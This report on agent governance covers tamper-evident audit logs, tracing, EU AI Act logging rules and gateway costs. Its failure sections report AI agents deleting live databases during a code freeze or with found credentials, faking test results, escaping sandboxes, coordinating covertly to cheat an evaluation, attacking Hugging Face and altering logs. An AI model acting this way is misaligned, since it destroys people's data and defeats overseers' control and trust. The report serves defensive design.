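A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. In *aiAuthZ*, each record's hash covers the previous record's hash, the record's own number and its contents. If H is the hash function, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the contents, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, then:

- h₁ = H(h₀, 1, r₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁, 2, r₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂, 3, r₃)

With invented hashes, cut to four characters, the retailer's chain might look like this:

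| Number | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 refund, allowed | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | $180 refund, denied | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | $620 refund, held for a supervisor | 7be2 | d905 |

If someone changes "denied" to "allowed" in record 2, a verifier recalculates the record's hash, gets 3f68 instead of 7be2, and reports the change. If the culprit also replaces the stored hash with 3f68, record 3 still contains 7be2 as its previous hash, so the link breaks there. The culprit can update that value too, which changes the hash of record 3 from d905 to, say, 91aa. The whole chain then passes verification, and only someone who kept a copy of d905 can tell that anything changed.

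Mixing a secret key into each hash stops someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key from forging valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a verifier caught all 500 attempts to tamper with keyed chains of ten records. The attempts included editing a record, removing one from the middle and swapping two, but none removed the last record.

The chain alone can't reveal that omission. If someone deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, recommends keeping the latest hash and the number of records somewhere else. A verifier checking for three records and a final hash of d905 will then reject a chain of two.

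A refund that never entered the log is even harder to detect, because the platform numbers records as it writes them and the omission leaves no gap in the numbers. Dai and colleagues had one agent's software keep a hash chain while leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

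| What someone does | Chain alone | Outside copy of the latest hash and count | Payment company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits record 2 only | Detects it | Detects it | Help only if the payment differs |
| Edits record 2 and recalculates the rest | Misses it | Detects it | Help only if the payment differs |
| Deletes record 3 | Misses it | Detects it | Help only if money moved |
| Pays a refund without logging it | Misses it | Misses it | Reveal it |

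### Signatures and outside copies

To check the hashes, an outside auditor needs the secret key that made them, and could then forge records too. A digital signature, like the one on the agent's token, avoids this because the auditor checks it with a public key, which can't create new signatures.

A signature doesn't protect against the retailer itself, which controls the private key and could sign a rewritten history. Detecting a rewrite requires a hash saved beforehand where the retailer can't alter it. The retailer could send the latest hash and record count to its auditor every hour, or write them to storage that blocks later changes. The hash is enough to expose a change, so the retailer doesn't have to send any customer data.

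If the copies go out hourly, someone could still delete up to an hour of records before the next copy. Copying more often shortens that period and adds little overhead.

Other companies sometimes already hold useful copies of the records. In one set of *Hearsay* runs, the model's provider had stored all 708 calls, and every one matched the researchers' ledger exactly.

### The ledger in *Five Primitives* and its costs

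Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a working system built by their company, Aurite AI, that combines these methods. The five primitives are discovering agents, identifying them, deciding whether an action may go ahead, recording what happened so that others can check it, and tracking what each agent consists of.

The system adds every authorization decision to a hash chain and signs it with a key that belongs to one customer. The key never leaves a separate key-management service. A customer can export the records and check them with an independent program, without using Aurite's systems.

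An export must also show which period it covers and whether it is complete. Oswal and Cadeddu insist that a system that can't determine whether an export is complete should report "not complete", and they admit that an earlier version got this wrong. They also admit a more serious weakness, which is that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again. A customer with an earlier export could prove the rewrite but not prevent it. If the retailer exports its records every month, it could detect later changes to the exported records, but not to records added since the last export.

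Oswal and Cadeddu list four drawbacks, including delay. Each record needs the hash of the one before it, so simultaneous requests have to queue. If adding and signing a record took 20 milliseconds, the ledger could handle 50 a second, and the last of 50 simultaneous refunds would wait one second. The platform could instead answer once it had safely queued the record, and sign it shortly afterwards. Customers would wait less, but someone could alter a record before the platform signed it. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore treat the timing of the signature as a security decision.

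The second drawback is that every agent needs an extra program beside it to obtain and renew its credentials, which they call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. The third is that an outage in the governance system stops every agent it governs, because the system fails closed. The last is the initial work. A governed agent needs several times as much code as an equivalent ungoverned one, but most of it is reusable, so the tenth agent takes far less work than the first.

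For fifty days during development, a program meant to verify the chain reported that it was ready while checking nothing, because the system treated an absence of errors as a sign of health. The retailer could guard against this by regularly giving its verifier a test chain with a broken link and raising an alarm if the verifier passes it.

The system runs only in a few private pilots, and the paper gives no measured results from them. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that simpler checks are enough when an agent has a few fixed actions, works within one company's systems and takes no actions that must be justified to outsiders. The refund agent has few actions, but customers and payment companies may dispute them. Storing a copy of the latest hash outside the company every hour would probably give the retailer most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

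### Traces and OpenTelemetry

Most companies already collect traces, which look like audit trails. A trace is a timed record of one task, made up of spans, one for each operation. The trace for the toaster oven task might have a six-second span for the whole agent run, with shorter spans inside it for two model calls, the order lookup and the failed refund call. An engineer can quickly see which step was slow or returned an error.

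OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, gives such data a common format so that one tool can read traces from many suppliers' software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers events, metrics, model spans and agent spans. The conventions standardize names for details such as the model's provider, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and the tool an agent called. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version, including conventions for MCP in version 1.39.

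The conventions are still changing. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for only the old name would miss newer records. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release there. The retailer should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

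Traces mainly help engineers find faults, so they may leave out what an audit needs. Engineers often need to read prompts and replies, but OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that standard conventions avoid capturing such sensitive data by default. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow calls, but it may omit the one refund that a customer disputes. The retailer would also probably have to add its own fields for permissions, rule versions and approvals.

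A sensible arrangement is to keep traces for debugging and a separate, unsampled audit record for every decision, with the same ticket number in both.

### The Copilot logging fault

In August 2025, a security researcher showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, could summarize a company's files without leaving a proper entry in a widely used audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that the researcher found the fault by accident on July 4, while testing software that relied on the log. The fault could therefore occur without anyone trying to hide their activity.

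Microsoft fixed the fault and told the researcher that the full fix would be out by August 17. It rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and didn't give it a public vulnerability number, on the grounds that customers had nothing to install. It told the researcher it had no plans to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the fault at a security conference a year earlier.

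The old logs stayed incomplete after the fix, so a company investigating a leak from that spring might wrongly conclude that nobody had opened the file. Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a fault that ends with the fix, but in this case customers needed to know which months' logs they couldn't rely on. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, since it would have protected only the entries that Copilot did write.

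A related gap appeared soon afterwards in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative change left no record, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One was turning off an agent's sign-in requirement. Microsoft fixed the logging for all four by October 2025, but it later became unreliable again for two of them. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

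Datadog found these gaps by making known changes, waiting a day and looking for the entries. The retailer could test its own platform the same way, by making ten test requests once a week and checking that all ten appear in the log. Repeating the test matters because, as with Copilot Studio, a working log can break again after an update.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These are mainly the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The retailer's recruitment agent probably falls into one of these groups, but its refund agent probably doesn't.

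| Duty | Who must meet it |
|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12) | The provider, usually the developer |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias (Article 14) | The provider |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 19) | The provider |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26) | The deployer, the organization using the system |
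| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | The deployer |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work (Article 26) | The deployer, if it is an employer |

These duties have not started yet. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. For most systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

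The retailer could therefore start using a recruitment agent in November 2027 and not be subject to these duties until it made a significant change to the agent. The definition hash would show that something had changed, but a lawyer would have to decide whether the change was significant.

The law is fairly general about what the logs must contain. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks, identifying substantial modifications and monitoring the system in use. It gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification. Zhao objects that a company can satisfy this article without keeping the records that would settle a particular claim, such as whether a person approved every rejection. Official standards may add some detail, but two of them, one international and one European, were still awaiting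 approval in September.

Six months is a minimum. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so if rejected applicants have a year to bring a discrimination claim, the retailer should keep the recruitment agent's logs for at least that long.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions subject to EU governance requirements must keep a high-risk system's logs as part of the records they already keep under financial services law. A bank that uses an agent to assess loan applications should therefore take its retention period from those laws rather than assume it can delete the logs after six months.

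### How long to keep the records

Keeping logs longer helps with late disputes but increases the damage from a leak. At 10,000 tickets a week, the refund agent's log would collect about 520,000 tickets a year, with customers' names, addresses and photographs of their kitchens. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

The retailer can keep most of the evidence without keeping most of the personal data. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents of each record and puts only a hash of them into the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents and adds a record of the erasure. This doesn't break the chain's verification, and the decision stays on record.

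Hashing alone doesn't make data anonymous, however. There are few enough phone numbers that anyone with the hash of one can hash them all until one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, provided the retailer deletes that value along with the contents.

Erasure also limits what an auditor can find. Two years later, the toaster oven's record would still show a $180 request and a correct denial under version 12. But without the customer's message, nobody could judge whether a person should have made an exception. The retailer might reasonably keep messages and photographs for a year, and decisions for as long as customers can bring claims. It should suspend deletion for any ticket in dispute.

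Staff have less say than customers in what the log records about them. It records who approved each request and when, so a manager could easily rank supervisors by how quickly they decide. This would be intrusive, and it would reward the quick, careless approvals that the log is supposed to expose. The AI Act's duty to inform workers probably wouldn't apply, because the refund agent is unlikely to be classed as high-risk.

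If the names were removed, no one could tell who approved a bad refund. The retailer could instead replace the names with codes in everyday reports and have someone outside the returns team keep the list that links codes to names. Anyone opening the list would need a specific case, and the platform would log each opening. Supervisors would remain accountable for individual decisions without their manager having a running record of how fast they worked.

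## How these controls fail

The best-documented failures of AI agents involve coding agents and models under test, rather than customer service agents. Coding agents run commands on live systems, so their mistakes do visible damage, which users often post about. Cyera, a company that sells data security software, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That count can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many agents ran safely over the same period. Individual cases are more useful because they usually show which control was missing.

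### An agent outside the platform

In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run commands on a developer's machine, allegedly deleted 48,000 of the developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. This wasn't a company deployment, but the same could happen wherever employees install agents themselves.

The retailer's gateway couldn't have stopped a deletion on a local machine. A search for unregistered agents might have found this one beforehand, but to protect the files, the developer needed either to run the agent in a container holding a copy of one project or to have a check on the machine that blocked mass deletions. Watching the screen would have helped little, because at about 466 files a second, a developer who reacted after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600.

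The retailer's audit trail would also have no record of such an agent, so an investigator would have to rely on the developer's account and any records that survived on the damaged machine.

### Permissions wider than the job

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, which builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* notes that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make any.

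The agent could evidently still change the database during the freeze. If declaring a freeze had made the agent's access read-only, the deletion would have failed however the model interpreted its instructions. Giving the agent a test copy and no access to the live database would have been safer still, since nobody would have had to remember to declare a freeze.

Replit's agent reportedly produced fake data and false test results, and wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. After a failure like this, a company should check the provider's records and backups before believing the agent's explanation.

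An agent that admits its mistakes can do just as much damage. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent admitted the mistake, but the backups restored only part of the data. Antipov blames the developer for giving the agent unrestricted rights.

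People and models can both easily confuse two databases. The mistake was harmful because the agent's credential worked on both. If it had worked only on the test database, the mistake would have produced an error message.

The same pattern seems to have occurred in television. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. It's hard to think of a task that would have required permission to delete the only finished version. The studio could have made the finished files read-only and kept a copy under a separate account.

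### A route around the gateway

An agent can also find access that nobody meant to give it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that in April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a coding tool, wiped a company's database in nine seconds. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task at the startup PocketOS when it found a credential in the code and used it to reach the production database. The company also lost its backups.

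The agent had permission to read the code, and the credential it found there gave it whatever access the credential allowed. A gateway would not have blocked or logged the direct connection to the database. Only the database host's records could show the deletion, and they might attribute it to the credential's owner rather than the agent.

PocketOS needed to keep credentials out of its code and set the database to refuse connections from unapproved programs. It also needed backups that the same credential couldn't delete. Those backups would have let PocketOS restore the database in an afternoon, though they wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

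### Removing credentials or relying on the model

Better models are less likely to use a credential they happen to find. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to measure this. The test gives a model a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. The sandbox has a deliberate weakness, and something outside it would help the model finish the task.

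*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported Anthropic's figures for models that used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Suppose the retailer's agents come across a useful stray credential ten times a week, or 520 times a year. They would use one about 203 times a year at Mythos 5's rate and about 16 times at Mythos 5.2's. If the retailer removes the credentials, the number falls to zero and stays there even if a supplier changes the model.

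The real numbers could be much lower, because the test scenarios are designed to tempt the models, which ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. They could also be higher, if the newer models behaved well partly because they recognized a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour.

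Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that newer models still reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. This restraint protects a file of customers' medical complaints less well than it protects a password, because opening the file already puts the data in the model's context.

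*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, says that models were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when they were given a clear description of it and its limits and told to stop and report problems. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting weaknesses and a check on each action before it ran, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. The retailer should use these measures because they are cheap, but Anthropic cautions that they don't replace a properly configured sandbox.

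An agent with open internet access can find keys that strangers have published by mistake. Cleaning up the retailer's own credentials won't prevent this, so the retailer also has to limit where its agents can connect.

### Allowed actions that broke the isolation between agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability, not in an ordinary company deployment. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and most of the activity came from a research model it never intended to release.

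Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this service as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack.

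The package service wasn't built to keep its users' activity separate, and agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to leave a message on the message board. A policy engine that checked each request would have classified the messages as use of a permitted tool. But to break into Hugging Face, the agents had to exploit flaws in the package service to reach the internet, then use credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed publicly.

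METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation was scored, so that the agents could cheat. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A retailer can also give its agents impossible tasks, such as a ticket about an order missing from the database. An agent needs an approved way to give up, such as passing the ticket to a representative, and its developers shouldn't score that as a failure.

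OpenAI had several warnings before the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | The problem continued into June |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| July 4–5 | The package service failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took it offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about |
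| July 8 | Agents found a new way to leave messages, a day after the evaluations resumed | The attack on Hugging Face followed on July 11–13 |

OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. One of Fortune's (2026) main findings was that OpenAI was unaware of the attack. Much of the evidence existed, but OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders hadn't understood how significant the messages were.

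Separate credentials and storage for each agent would have made the message board harder to build, but OpenAI also needed to test whether the separation worked. One way is to have a test agent leave a harmless marker everywhere it can write, then have another agent look for it. The company should repeat the test after every repair, since these agents found a new channel within about two days of OpenAI's fixes. Shared notes on customers' accounts might be such a channel for the 40 copies of the retailer's refund agent. If one copy wrote a planted instruction into a note, the other 39 could read it.

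The records held up better than the isolation did. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified tool results in roughly 7% of them, though only in small ways. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents changed some logs they could reach, but that the investigators didn't see them alter the source of the transcripts during the period studied. This is good evidence for keeping records where agents can't write to them, but those records can still be hard to use. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

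OpenAI argues that its ordinary products are much safer than this test environment. In a later experiment, its production instructions and software made models, at best, 100 or more times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging for companies that use those products, but they are OpenAI's own assessment, and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research didn't cover how well the safeguards worked.

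Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during evaluations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic was mistaken about this isolation, because a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Trying to load a public web page from inside each sandbox before the tests would probably have revealed the connection.

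Finding the incidents afterwards took much longer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. A fourth had also been recorded, but its transcripts were not on the list of records to search. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The retailer should know where every agent's records are before it has to investigate an agent.

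### A fault in the platform itself

The platform that checks agents can have security flaws. In January 2026, the security company AppOmni disclosed one in ServiceNow's software, which companies use to manage IT support and other internal work. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reports that an outsider who knew only an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and trigger actions by AI agents. If the employee was an administrator, the outsider could create new accounts to use later.

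ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026) traces the flaw to the connection between ServiceNow's new agents and an older chatbot with weak identity checks. The weakness mattered far more once the chatbot could reach agents that took actions. A company that connects its own agents to an old system should retest that system's login, even if it has worked without trouble for years.

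ServiceNow has not observed anyone exploiting the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation*. PointGuard AI's *ServiceNow “BodySnatcher” AI Platform Vulnerability (CVE-2025-12420)* dates the fix to October 30, 2025, the same month AppOmni reported the problem. MITRE published the public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), 74 days later, on January 12. The delay gave ServiceNow time to distribute the fix before attackers learned of the flaw, but customers still running an old version might not have known that updating was urgent.

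Task rules offer little protection against a false identity. If an outsider passed as one of the retailer's representatives and requested a $400 refund on a recent order, the policy engine would allow it because the request would appear to come from an authorized employee. The log would name that employee, who had done nothing. A careful auditor might notice that there was no matching login, but only by comparing the log with the records of the company's sign-in service.

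Stronger authentication was the direct remedy, but narrow permissions would have limited the damage. With them, an outsider who reached the refund agent could not use it to create administrator accounts. According to eSecurity Planet, the risk is greatest where agents run with elevated privileges.

A fault can also weaken a control without letting anyone in, as the gaps in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log did.

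### One platform as a single point of failure

ThaiCERT reports that 85% of Fortune 500 companies use ServiceNow, so one flaw could have exposed many of the largest American firms. A central governance platform creates the same problem inside one company. An intruder who controls a refund agent can issue refunds, but one who controls the platform can register new agents, widen the permissions of existing ones and approve their requests.

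Suppose a company splits 200 agents evenly among 20 separate control systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious break-in every year. If the break-ins are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one in a year.

| | 20 separate systems | One platform, equally secure | One platform, better defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in at each system | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of any break-in | 33% | 2% | 0.5% |
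| Agents exposed by one break-in | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Average number exposed per year | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If a central platform and separate platforms for groups of ten agents are equally secure, the average number of compromised agents is the same, but the central platform probably leads to more harm. An intruder who controls all 200 agents can use one to read customer data and another to send it out, which might be impossible with any single group of ten. The central platform is also a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more effort on it, and its true risk of compromise could be above 2%. If it fails closed, an outage would also stop all 200 agents.

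The counterargument is that scattered controls are harder to inspect and repair. If the 20 systems share a faulty component, 20 teams have to find it and install the fix, and an attacker needs only one team to be late. The shared fault also invalidates the assumption that break-ins are independent. A single platform lets the company hire better specialists, test one set of defences thoroughly and repair each flaw once. Those advantages could justify the 0.5% in the table, although nobody has good data on the real figure.

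OpenAI's experience supports part of this reply. Its staff saw pieces of the problem in May, June and early July without recognizing how serious it was, and the company is now centralizing its response to incidents. But OpenAI also recommends overlapping, independent controls and warns against assuming that any one is fully robust. Central records and a central response team would have helped in July, but that doesn't mean one system should hold every power.

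The retailer can keep one set of rules and one audit trail while leaving some authority outside the platform. Its payment system could require a supervisor to log in separately for any refund of $500 or more, even if the platform reports the refund as approved. The retailer could also require two administrators to agree before the platform widens an agent's permissions, and the platform should hold no credential that can delete the backups. An intruder who took over the platform could still issue many refunds under $500 before anyone noticed, so the payment system needs its own daily limit on total refunds.

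## What central control costs as the number of agents grows

The retailer's refund agent needs one registry entry, a few rules and a supervisor for large payments. Uber, which has more than 10,000 internal services, has more than 1,500 agents active each month. Together they complete over 60,000 runs a week. Uber put the agents behind one gateway and registry, and its engineers have described the system in detail.

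### How Uber turns its services into tools

Before Uber had a gateway, each team connected its own agents to the services they needed. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, which summarizes a 2026 talk by Uber's Meghana Somasundara and Rush Tehrani, describes hundreds of custom connections that other teams couldn't reuse. Uber also had no overall view of which agents called which services, or what data they read.

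The platform now generates these connections. Every service already has a file that defines the requests it accepts. A program collects the files, and a language model writes tool descriptions from the names and comments in them. The gateway then makes the results available to agents as MCP tools. The engineers who own a service choose which of its tools agents may use and can correct the descriptions.

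Each correction becomes a proposed code change, which Uber's security software scans, according to ZenML's *Scaling Model Context Protocol (MCP) Infrastructure for Enterprise Agentic AI* (2026). If the scan finds nothing wrong, the system attaches the report and deploys the new version. Uber also rescans its existing code for risky descriptions and accidentally exposed services, and puts tools from outside companies through extra checks. Approval of an internal tool therefore seems to depend mainly on its owner's judgement and an automatic scan. That is fast enough for thousands of services, but ZenML points out that code comments are often outdated, so the model may describe something the service no longer does. A security scan is unlikely to detect that error.

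Uber also blocks requests that change data and could bring down critical services, according to Somasundara in FindTube's transcript of the talk, *How Uber Runs 60K AI Agents*. The platform logs the operations it allows. Agents can still make other changes, and one Uber coding agent, Minions, produces about 1,800 code changes a week. The speakers didn't explain how Uber decides which services are critical, or what an agent should do if it has a good reason to change one. Blocking all writes to the retailer's payment system would stop every refund, so the retailer has to limit refund amounts instead.

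Uber's developers can narrow an agent's access further by picking individual tools and fixing some of their inputs in advance. At the retailer, the ticketing system could set the order number in the refund tool, so the model would never have to supply it.

*Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes how Uber keeps track of who is acting. Whenever an agent calls another agent or the gateway, it gets a new token that works only for that destination and expires within minutes. The token lists the employee who started the task and every agent involved since, so the gateway can consider the whole chain, much as Tallam proposes. In May 2026, Uber was still finding and rewriting calls from agents older than this design.

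### What Uber's figures leave out

Most of Uber's published figures measure activity. ZenML notes that they don't include task completion rates, user satisfaction or the distribution of failures. Every figure in the talk could be accurate even if one run in 1,000 did serious damage, which would be 60 runs a week. To judge safety, an outsider would need to know how many calls the guardrails blocked, how many of those were legitimate, and how many harmful calls got through.

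Even the number of agents is hard to interpret. The talk puts the number of agents active each month at 1,500, but also mentions thousands on Uber's no-code tool alone. DoorDash's gateway has just over 30 agents and services behind it and handles millions of tool calls a week (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026, *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access*). Mathew and colleagues write that one task at Uber may involve dozens of calls. At 30 calls a run, Uber's agents would make 1.8 million a week, so the two gateways may do similar amounts of work even though Uber counts 50 times as many agents.

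The financial return is no clearer. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). In May, Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers: "That link is not there yet." Bloomberg reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*). In August, Uber's technology chief said that the cost per token had fallen, partly because of better caching. But he didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing overall, as Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*.

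These costs come from running models rather than governing them. A gateway can record which team spent the money, but not whether the spending benefited customers.

### Fees, delay and the costs that are harder to see

Central control has at least six kinds of cost. Public evidence on most of them is thin.

| Cost | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| Platform fees | List prices |
| Delay | Uber's measurements of one step over a few days |
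| Refused legitimate work | Tests, but no figures from daily use at Uber or DoorDash |
| Rule upkeep | No measurement from either company |
| Outages | No measurement from either company |
| Dependence on a vendor | No measurement from either company |

Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) prices Agent 365 at $15 per user per month, or $99 for a larger bundle that includes it. Agents don't need their own licences, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026). Employees who delegate their access to an agent need a licence, and so does the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent with its own access.

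Suppose 60 representatives hand tickets to the refund agent, and four managers own all the retailer's agents. The retailer would need 64 licenses at $15 each, or $960 a month, and would pay the same if those managers took on another hundred agents. However, Microsoft recommends licensing everyone who interacts with agents, which would cost $12,000 a month for 800 employees. Each licensed office employee must also have Microsoft 365 E5, an expensive tier, or two separate security packages.

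Every Microsoft cloud customer gets the registry, agent identities and the ability to block an agent at no extra charge. The paid licence adds sign-in rules, threat detection and controls on an agent's tools. The retailer could list its agents for free and start paying when it wanted to limit them more precisely.

AWS charges for each request that the policy engine checks, with no minimum fee, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*. Serverworks' *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する* (2026), a Japanese guide to the prices in March, lists $0.000025 per check and $5 per million tool calls, or $0.00003 per call in total. If the refund agent makes six calls on each of 10,000 tickets a week, the retailer pays $1.80, plus charges for logging and data transfer. At the same rate, 1.8 million calls would cost $54, while the 25 hours that supervisors spend on reviews would cost $750 at $30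 an hour.

Uber's security checks add little delay. In a chart covering about four days, 99% of token exchanges took less than 40 milliseconds, and most of the time 99% took less than 10. According to Port, a software vendor that wrote up another Uber talk, Uber requires the separate checks on model calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. In a task with 30 token exchanges at 40 milliseconds each and 20 model calls at the 100-millisecond limit, these steps would add 3.2 seconds, not counting the time the gateway takes to evaluate its rules. A programmer waiting an hour for a finished feature wouldn't notice that delay, but a customer in a live chat might.

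A gateway can also save money. Uber's agents used to receive descriptions of many tools before they started work and reprocess them repeatedly. Uber replaced the descriptions with one tool that finds the others when needed, shortened the replies and let agents write small scripts for the heaviest jobs. Port reports that these changes cut token use by more than 40%. Port sells a similar platform, but the saving is plausible because providers charge for the text that models read.

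Refusing legitimate work could be a far greater burden than running the checks. At 2 million calls a week, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.1% would interrupt agents 2,000 times a week. The error rate for whole tasks can be much higher. In Noyan's test, the classifier and ceiling left nearly a quarter of tasks without a permission they needed. DoorDash first runs new rate limits in shadow mode, which shows what they would have rejected, so it has some of the data needed to estimate this burden, though Kodwani and Vlasov don't publish it.

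A gateway makes rules easier to maintain mainly because teams no longer have to connect each agent to each tool. DoorDash, for example, has more than 200 MCP servers. Connecting 30 agents directly to 200 of them would take 6,000 connections, compared with 230 registrations at a gateway. Most agents need only a few servers, so the actual saving is smaller, but it grows with every agent and server.

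The registrations also need upkeep. If each agent's entry needs an hour-long review twice a year, 1,500 agents require 3,000 hours a year, or nearly two full-time jobs. Changes between reviews may add more work. The retailer's definition hash covers the descriptions of an agent's tools, so correcting a typo in the description of a tool used by 300 agents would change all 300 hashes and send the entries back to their owners. A large company would do better to approve the new description once and reopen only the entries of high-risk agents.

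An outage also affects more work as the company grows. Uber averages about 360 runs an hour, so an hour's outage at a gateway that fails closed would hold up hundreds of runs in unrelated departments. DoorDash sends internal and customer-facing traffic through separate proxies, mainly to contain attacks from the internet. The separation should also keep some faults from stopping both, although the proxies share code.

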